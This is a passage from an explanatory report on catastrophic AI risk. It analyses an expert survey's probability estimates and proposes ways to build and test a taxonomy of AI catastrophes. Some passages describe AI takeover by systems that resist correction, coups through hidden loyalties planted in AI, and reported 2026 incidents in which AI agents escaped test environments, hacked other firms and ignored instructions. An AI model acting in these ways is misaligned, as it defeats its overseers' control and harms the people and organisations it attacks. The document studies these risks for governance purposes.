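| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 7% |

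"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Power centralisation" includes coups and an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. "AI misalignment" is broader than AI takeover. For example, one expert expected many narrow systems to cause smaller economic and social damage by pursuing goals such as profit too single-mindedly.

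Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means they recomputed the average many times, each time from a random redraw of the experts. An interval therefore reflects how much the average depends on who took part, not how widely the experts disagreed or how likely they are to be right. The intervals overlap so much that a different panel could easily have ranked the leading risks differently.

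With mitigation, five risks stayed above 10%. Four are the risks in the table at 11% or 12%, and the fifth is inequality and unemployment, also at 11%. The probability for competitive dynamics fell by more than half, but it fell by only about two fifths for power centralisation and by less than a third for environmental harm. One expert called power centralisation stubborn because the companies that build AI are often also the best placed to profit from it. These comparisons are rough because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

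### What the threshold lets in

A million deaths is a far worse disaster than a loss of $100 billion. US government agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, a million deaths equal a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, so it is hardly a catastrophe for civilisation.

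The lower threshold matters because a risk had to cross only one to count as catastrophic. MIT FutureTech explains that when several kinds of harm were possible, experts had to use the highest level that any of them reached. This probably raised the figures for economic risks in particular. One panellist argued that AI had already caused "substantial" harm if 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 had each lost a year's work. By the same reasoning, unemployment would count as catastrophic if two million such workers lost $100 billion in total, even if nobody died and most of them found new jobs the year after.

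Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after people testing the survey objected that some risks already cost more than that each year. They acknowledge that the thresholds may still not match, and suggest a lasting authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The top level also has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed two million people and one that killed everyone would both count as catastrophic. Two risks can therefore have the same percentage even if one is far more likely to end in extinction. Someone could accept every number in the table and still think AI takeover deserves most of the attention.

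The survey's scale hardly fitted one risk, the welfare of AI systems, which matters morally if such systems can suffer. None of the ten areas of harm covered harm to AI systems, so the instructions told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Their comments show that they understood the task very differently. One thought there was almost certainly no risk, but that if there was one, the suffering could far exceed that of all factory farming so far. Another worried about people making bad decisions because they wrongly believed AI systems could suffer. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warn against reading its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant. Their statement that all 24 risks stayed above 5% even with mitigation is therefore weak evidence about this one.

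### Who gave the estimates

Apart from one question about their main concerns, the experts rated only risks on which they said they had expertise. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, with the fewest for environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists for their knowledge, but specialists may also be unusually worried about the risks they study. A biologist who thinks AI will never help anyone to make a weapon has little reason to spend years studying the danger. Of the 826 experts whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey, and they may be more worried about AI than those who didn't.

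Because the panels differed, a gap between the estimates for two risks may partly reflect who made them. If weapons specialists tend to be more pessimistic than privacy specialists, weapons will get a higher estimate even when the two risks are equally likely to become catastrophic.

A few very high answers can also raise an average considerably. If nine experts give a catastrophe a probability of 1% and a tenth gives it 50%, the average is 5.9%, while the median (the middle answer) is 1%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, so this effect could be large.

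### Why forecasters give lower figures

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced much lower estimates. Its 169 participants, who made predictions and tried to persuade one another, included specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These figures cover all causes, including nuclear war and natural pandemics.

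Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe before 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. The highest figure from their own Delphi study, 21.5%, is about sixty times the top of that range. But a catastrophe in the tournament meant about 800 million deaths, so a disaster that killed two million people would count in the Delphi study but not in the tournament. The tournament's headline figures are also medians, which a few very high estimates barely affect.

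Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose standard, since an estimate of 20% would meet it even if the true probability were 2%.

The threshold cannot explain the whole disagreement, because specialists and superforecasters also differ when they answer the same question. In the tournament, specialists gave roughly a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the lower figure for its most optimistic scenario. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) A follow-up project in 2023 brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute,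 which ran both projects.

Their record so far doesn't show which group to trust. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's short-term questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on three tests of language models, specialists had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that models later achieved, while superforecasters had given only 9%, 7% and 20%.

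This is a reason to distrust very low estimates that assume slow progress, but it is not direct evidence that the higher ones are right, because a person can underestimate how quickly AI will improve and still be correct that people will keep it safe. The Delphi study's last round ended in November 2025, so its figures do not account for anything AI has done since.

### Why adding the percentages fails

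The probabilities of the 18 risks cannot be added to find the chance that at least one occurs, because adding works only if no two of the risks can occur together. Each probability is at least 10%, so the total would be at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability.

Even for the five risks with the highest average severity, the probability that at least one becomes catastrophic could lie almost anywhere. Call the probabilities of the separate risks p1 to p5. Then

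the largest of p1 to p5 ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p1 + p2 + p3 + p4 + p5

The five figures are 21.5%, 21.0%, 18.0%, 16.6% and 12.8%. The lower limit is 21.5%, which would be correct if the other four catastrophes happened only in futures where the first one did. The upper limit is 89.9%, which would be correct if no two ever happened together. If the five were independent, the probability that none happened would be

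0.785 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.834 × 0.872 ≈ 0.37

and the probability of at least one would be about 63%. This illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate a joint probability, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) adds that the figures should not be combined into one.

One reason is that the categories overlap. If someone used AI to design a disease, the resulting pandemic could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Suppose 15 percentage points of each figure came from the same possible events. The chance of a catastrophe in at least one category would then be 21.5 + 21.0 − 15 = 27.5%, rather than the 42.5% you get by adding the two figures.

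Competitive dynamics overlaps with the others differently, by making them more likely. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. If a race led a company to release an unsafe model and the model killed a million people, adding the figures would count those deaths twice, under both competitive dynamics and the model's failure.

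Even risks that don't overlap can share causes. If five independent risks each have a 20% chance of becoming catastrophic, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 67%. But the risks might all depend on the quality of government, each having a 2% chance under good government and a 38% chance under bad government. If good and bad government are equally likely, each risk still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to about 50% because the catastrophes tend to come together. The futures with bad government are worse, however, since several catastrophes may strike at once.

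Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic difficulty in *Dark Speculation*. Analysts can add probabilities only for events that are separate and can be described, but some AI catastrophes may be ones that nobody has imagined. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, specifying the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Two people estimating the probability of such a specific event at least have the same event in mind, which is doubtful when they estimate the probability of "power centralisation".

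A set of detailed scenarios would still leave gaps, and detail can make a scenario seem more likely than it is. But detailed scenarios would make double counting easier to spot, because an analyst could check whether two of them describe the same disaster.

### What the figures say about the breadth of risk

Early surveys of AI risk mostly asked how large the danger was, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. In one from 2012 to 2014, people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20%, and technical AI researchers put it at around 7%. A 2021 survey by Sam Clarke and two co-authors avoided the problem of addition by asking researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose such a catastrophe had already happened and to say how it had probably come about. The options included several forms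 of AI takeover or loss of control, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

The researchers disagreed considerably, and no scenario stood out as the expected one. Their answers are shares of one total, so they can be added. If the chance of an existential catastrophe were 10% and war had a share of 15%, war would account for 1.5 percentage points. The survey is old, and it covered a small field in which many people knew one another. Still, it concerned permanent disasters, which the Delphi study's threshold does not single out, and its respondents came from the field where worry about takeover is most common.

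The Delphi study supports a similar conclusion about smaller catastrophes in the near future. In the question about main concerns, every expert could choose up to three of all 24 risks, so differences between the panels don't matter. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation and influence with 22.1%. If everyone had chosen three risks at random, each would have received 12.5%. The experts clearly had preferences, but no risk was chosen by close to a majority.

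This breadth doesn't depend on the exact percentages. If every figure in the study were ten times too high, 18 risks would still have at least a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, by the study's mixed definition, and misalignment would still not stand out from the rest. Power centralisation and misalignment have nearly the same figure, so a legislator would find it hard to justify leaving power centralisation out of a law on the grounds that experts consider it much less likely. The figures cannot show that all these risks threaten civilisation or deserve equal funding.

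## Building and testing a taxonomy that covers the whole range

Experts worry about many kinds of failure, so a taxonomy needs a place for each. But adding more classes isn't enough, because the published schemes put the Minab school strike in different classes, and none of their labels recorded the ignored warnings.

### Purpose and unit

A taxonomy's purpose determines what it has to record. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes legal definitions from taxonomies. If two countries define an "incident" differently, a company working in both has a problem, because the definitions determine its legal duties. Two different taxonomies can coexist, since one can explain why systems fail and the other can identify whom they hurt. The purpose assumed here is to help a government check that somebody is responsible for preventing each kind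 of catastrophe.

The next step is to choose what to classify. For catastrophes that haven't happened, a practical unit is the scenario, meaning one pathway from a hazard to an outcome. Past events are harder to count, and Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Suppose a flawed model recommends wrong doses in 40 hospitals and one patient dies in each. Recording 40 separate incidents makes the problem look minor, but recording only one hides where the deaths happened. An analyst can instead make an entry for each death and group them under a parent entry for the flaw. This would also avoid the gap that the words "single incident" create in American law.

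### Separate fields and several labels

Each scenario then gets a record with six fields:

- Cause: the hazard, the weakness that lets it do harm, and whether anyone intended the harm or knew of the danger.
- Pathway: how the harm spreads.
- Outcome: the state of the world at the end.
- Speed: how long the pathway takes.
- Reversibility: whether people could recover, and what might stop them.
- Who can act: the people able to interrupt the pathway, and until when.

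Chin's dimensions cover much of the first two fields but not the last three.

Coders should be able to put several labels in one field. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) reports an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident in its first 41 incidents. Its coders marked each label as "known" or "potential", and just over half were "potential". Such a mark would suit uncertain cases like the Minab strike. Slattery and colleagues put each risk in only the most relevant subdomain, which makes counting easier but hides overlaps, such as that between weapons and dangerous capabilities.

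Giving one case several labels works only with written rules for borderline cases. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), which classifies how organisations respond to AI incidents, gives worked examples. If a court orders a company to pay damages, coders record both a court action and a payment. If a company publicly denies responsibility but fixes part of the problem, coders record the denial and the repair separately.

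The record should also link related scenarios and state how they are related. One link might show that a race between companies makes accidents more likely, and another that a terrorist attack can make people accept surveillance that a later dictator could use. A third kind of link would mark two entries as the same event under different names, so that nobody counts it twice.

Some scenarios will still fit nowhere, so the scheme needs an "other" class that someone reviews regularly. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy that sorts incidents by AI method and predates the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other". Adding classes solves that problem but makes old and new counts hard to compare. If analysts keep the original description of every event, they can recode a sample of old records and see how far the counts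 shift.

### Systems, spread and vulnerability

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) classifies risks by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or contain it. Most lists of AI risks start from a threat instead. In the paper's example, people lack the technology to deflect an asteroid, and its impact throws up dust that spreads through the air and blocks the sunlight that crops need.

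A volcanic super-eruption or a nuclear war could also darken the sky, so ways of producing food without sunlight would help against all three. Planners who sort risks by threat might assign them to three agencies and miss the shared remedy.

The question about prevention separates scenarios that otherwise look alike. A pandemic that spreads because governments spent too little on monitoring animal diseases needs a different remedy from one that starts with a laboratory leak. Avin and colleagues left this question out of their table because it splits each scenario into many narrower ones. Their approach also fits some AI failures badly. They define critical systems as those humanity needs to survive in its current form, but a permanent dictatorship could keep farms and hospitals running.

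Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter first published in 2018, separate a hazard from vulnerability and exposure. An earthquake is a hazard, weak buildings are a vulnerability, and building in an earthquake zone creates exposure. They write

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a faulty AI update, 60% of power companies would install it, and half of those could not run their networks by hand. The expected share of companies that lose power is 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3% a year. Halving any of the three numbers halves the result. AI developers can reduce the 1%, but only the power companies can train their staff to run the networks by hand.

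The formula is less useful for a hazard so strong that no preparation helps. Liu and colleagues accept this for a physics experiment that would make the Earth uninhabitable, and Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably put superintelligence in the same group. The three factors also stop being independent when the hazard is an intelligent attacker, because an attacker will look for the weakest target.

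Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by origin. Some are part of being human, such as our need for food. Others result from omission, negligence or intention. Their example of an intentional vulnerability is a nuclear force kept ready to launch on warning, because governments accept a higher risk of accidental war in return for readiness. Knowing the origin helps in choosing a remedy. Money may be enough where nobody has built a safeguard, but a government that accepts a vulnerability in return for some benefit has to be persuaded to give up that benefit.

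### Fault trees and unsafe control

Engineers have two methods for finding pathways that a list of threats would miss. In a fault tree, they start with an outcome and work back to the conditions that would produce it. For the outcome "most of a country's hospitals cannot treat emergencies for two weeks", three things must be true together: the hospitals' AI systems stop, staff cannot work without them, and repairs take more than two weeks. Any one of several causes could stop the AI systems, such as a shared fault, a cyberattack, a power cut, or a supplier that withdraws its service in a legal dispute.

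A list of AI threats would probably include the fault and the attack but might well omit the legal dispute, in which nothing malfunctions and nobody attacks. The tree also shows that training staff to work without AI would help whichever of the four causes occurred.

Systems-theoretic process analysis, which Barrett and colleagues apply to AI, is a method for finding unsafe control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then diagram who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. They look for instructions that would be dangerous if given, not given, given at the wrong time, or stopped too soon. Finally, they ask how each of these could happen.

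If the press reports about Minab are right, the missing instruction was an order to cancel the strike, and the warnings were the information that should have prompted it. This analysis raises the question of whether the warnings reached someone with the authority to cancel, whereas a threat list might contain only "targeting error".

Barrett and colleagues apply the method to a fairly simple control system and leave systems with many AI agents or no single controller to later work. The method therefore suits hospitals and armies better than gradual disempowerment, where nobody controls the whole process. Both methods also need someone to name the bad outcome first. An engineer who starts from power cuts will never identify the suffering of digital minds, so the analysis should start from a broad set of outcomes such as Ord's or Bostrom's.

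### Six scenarios and a real case

The table fills in the six fields for one scenario from each family of failure. The entries are judgements, and some are disputed.

| Scenario | Cause | Pathway | Outcome | Speed | Reversibility | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident: hospitals' AI fails | Unintended flaw; no manual fallback | One update reaches many hospitals | Mass deaths | Hours to weeks | Services can recover | Suppliers and hospitals, mostly beforehand |
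| War: false nuclear alarm | Sensor error; rivalry and little time to decide | One side strikes and the other retaliates | Mass deaths, perhaps collapse | Minutes to days | Uncertain | Governments and commanders, until launch |
| Deliberate harm: coup by hidden loyalty | A company head plants the loyalty on purpose | The army adopts the systems, which then obey the plotter | Rule by a few people | Years to prepare, days to carry out | Hard if AI protects the regime | Auditors and army buyers, before adoption |
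| Slow failure: gradual disempowerment | Competition to replace people; no intent needed | Institutions stop depending on people | People lose influence | Probably decades | Disputed | Voters, legislators and owners, mainly early on |
| Lasting moral failure: lock-in of mistaken values | Rulers who don't see that their values are wrong | Obedient AI enforces an unchangeable constitution | A grave wrong that continues | Years to set up, centuries of effects | Very hard | The people who write the constitution |
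| AI takeover | A system with aims nobody meant it to have | It gains power and resists correction | Extinction or rule by AI | Disputed | Very hard, because AI resists | Developers and governments, before they lose control |

The coup and the takeover look similar in the outcome column because most people lose power in both, but their causes differ, and so do the people who could intervene. In the last four rows, the best time to act comes before most people would see any harm, so a government that waited for visible damage would probably act too late.

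Events from 2026 show how to fill in a record when the facts are incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the victims included the AI platform Hugging Face and three other firms. *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes an earlier case, in May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website.

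An analyst could give each event its own entry and link them as similar, without assuming that they share a cause. Under "cause", the analyst could record the escape from testing as known, and list a misaligned aim and a flaw in the test environment as possible labels, which could both be right. The pathway runs from a test to other organisations' computers, and the outcome is unauthorised access, far below any threshold for catastrophe. Speed and reversibility can stay "unknown" until someone establishes them.

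Those who can act include the developers, the organisations that run the targeted systems and the EU's AI Office. The office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies.

These events are evidence that developers can lose control of agents during testing. They don't show that the agents wanted power, so the analyst should link them to AI takeover as a possible warning rather than classify them as small takeovers. Such warnings are easily lost, because Sidhu and colleagues find that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, although older high-risk industries do.

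### Testing coverage

A scheme's builders will naturally think of scenarios that fit it, so other people should supply the test cases. Suppose they draw 50 scenarios at random from a large collection that the builders never saw, and all 50 fit without using an "other" category. If 5.8% of the collection didn't fit, this would happen only about 5% of the time. The builders can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than about 6% of the scenarios in the collection don't fit, but they learn nothing about scenarios missing from it.

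Avin and colleagues propose combining labels, which can suggest some of the missing scenarios. In the table, the slow loss of influence is unintended and the coup ends quickly. Combining "slow" with "intended" suggests a company that spends twenty years making a country dependent on its AI and then dictates terms to the government. Avin and colleagues warn that even trying every combination would not rule out surprises.

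Vague classes also make this test too easy to pass, since a scheme with the single class "bad events" would cover everything. A second test is to take pairs of scenarios that need different remedies and check that their records differ. One pair could be two versions of the Minab strike, one in which the warnings reached the officers who approved the target and one in which they did not.

### Testing agreement

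A class is of little use if two people apply it differently. Suppose two coders independently sort 50 scenarios and agree on 35, or 70%. Some of that agreement is luck. If each had assigned labels at random, but used each label as often as before, they might have agreed on 40%. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5

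Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On a common scale, 0.41 to 0.60 counts as "moderate". With only 50 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.29 to 0.71, or from "fair" to "substantial". The 15 disagreements may be more informative than the score. If most of them involve the same two labels, the builders should rewrite the rule that separates those labels.

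Published agreement rates vary widely:

- For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts classified ten incidents. Kappa, weighted to give credit for near agreement, was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act.
- Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, checked passages from company documents against Slattery and colleagues' 24 risks. Kappa between pairs of people was 0.43 to 0.72 on whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk. On which risks it acknowledged, the average overlap was 0.48 to 0.64, where overlap is the number of labels both people chose divided by the number that either chose.
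- In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three of the taxonomy's authors labelled five AI security incidents, with an overlap of 0.65 to 0.78.
- *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 on 31 technical failures, using only four root causes and a rulebook that the team had already revised.

The last result suggests that a narrow scheme with tested rules can be very reliable. Engineers sorting technical failures probably also have better information than someone reading a news report. None of these studies tested whether coders agree on how to classify imagined catastrophes. The low score for severity is especially worrying because severity determines whether an event counts as a catastrophe, but ten incidents are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

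Rare labels need a separate test because coders can agree on nearly every case by not applying them. For one rare category, Popchanovska and colleagues report 97% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.17, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 96% agreement. Catastrophic labels will be rare in any collection of real incidents, so the test set should include extra cases where they might apply.

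AI could do much of the coding. In the study of company documents, a language model agreed with people at least about as well as the people agreed with one another. But models share many errors, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence that a rule is clear than agreement between two people.

### From a full record to a short list

A minister or company director might find six fields with several labels each too complex to act on. More fields also mean more disagreement between coders. If two coders agree on each field 90% of the time, independently of the other fields, their full records match only 53% of the time (0.9^6). These are good reasons to give a minister a short list instead of the full record, and to drop any field that never changes a decision. They are weaker reasons to stop keeping the full record, because people can check a short list more easily when they can see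 what it leaves out.

Stix and colleagues plotted 12 loss-of-control scenarios by severity and by how hard each would be to stop, then similarly reduced the graph to three named degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Policymakers can use the three names, and anyone who doubts a classification can check it against the graph.

Grouping the table's rows by who can act turns the six scenarios into four instructions:

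- AI developers: keep systems correctable, and let outside auditors look for hidden loyalties.
- Hospitals and other vital services: practise working without AI.
- Governments with nuclear weapons: keep enough time and a second, independent check before any launch.
- Legislators: make sure that people can still overturn AI decisions and amend the constitution.

Some evidence suggests that risk lists should differ by role. Saeri and colleagues found that 85% of the general-purpose AI developers in their sample publicly acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample included only publicly traded companies, which excluded several leading developers, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it. Still, companies that choose what to disclose often leave out risks that experts consider severe. Saeri and colleagues recommend a standard set of risks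 for every company, plus others matched to its industry and its role in AI.

The four instructions don't cover mass attacks, because the table's only example of deliberate harm is a coup. The analyst would find this gap before publication by checking the short list against a wider set of scenarios. A natural fix is to add an instruction telling developers to restrict access to dangerous abilities. If the record links mass attacks to coups, the analyst will see that this advice conflicts with preventing a coup and can word the instruction accordingly.
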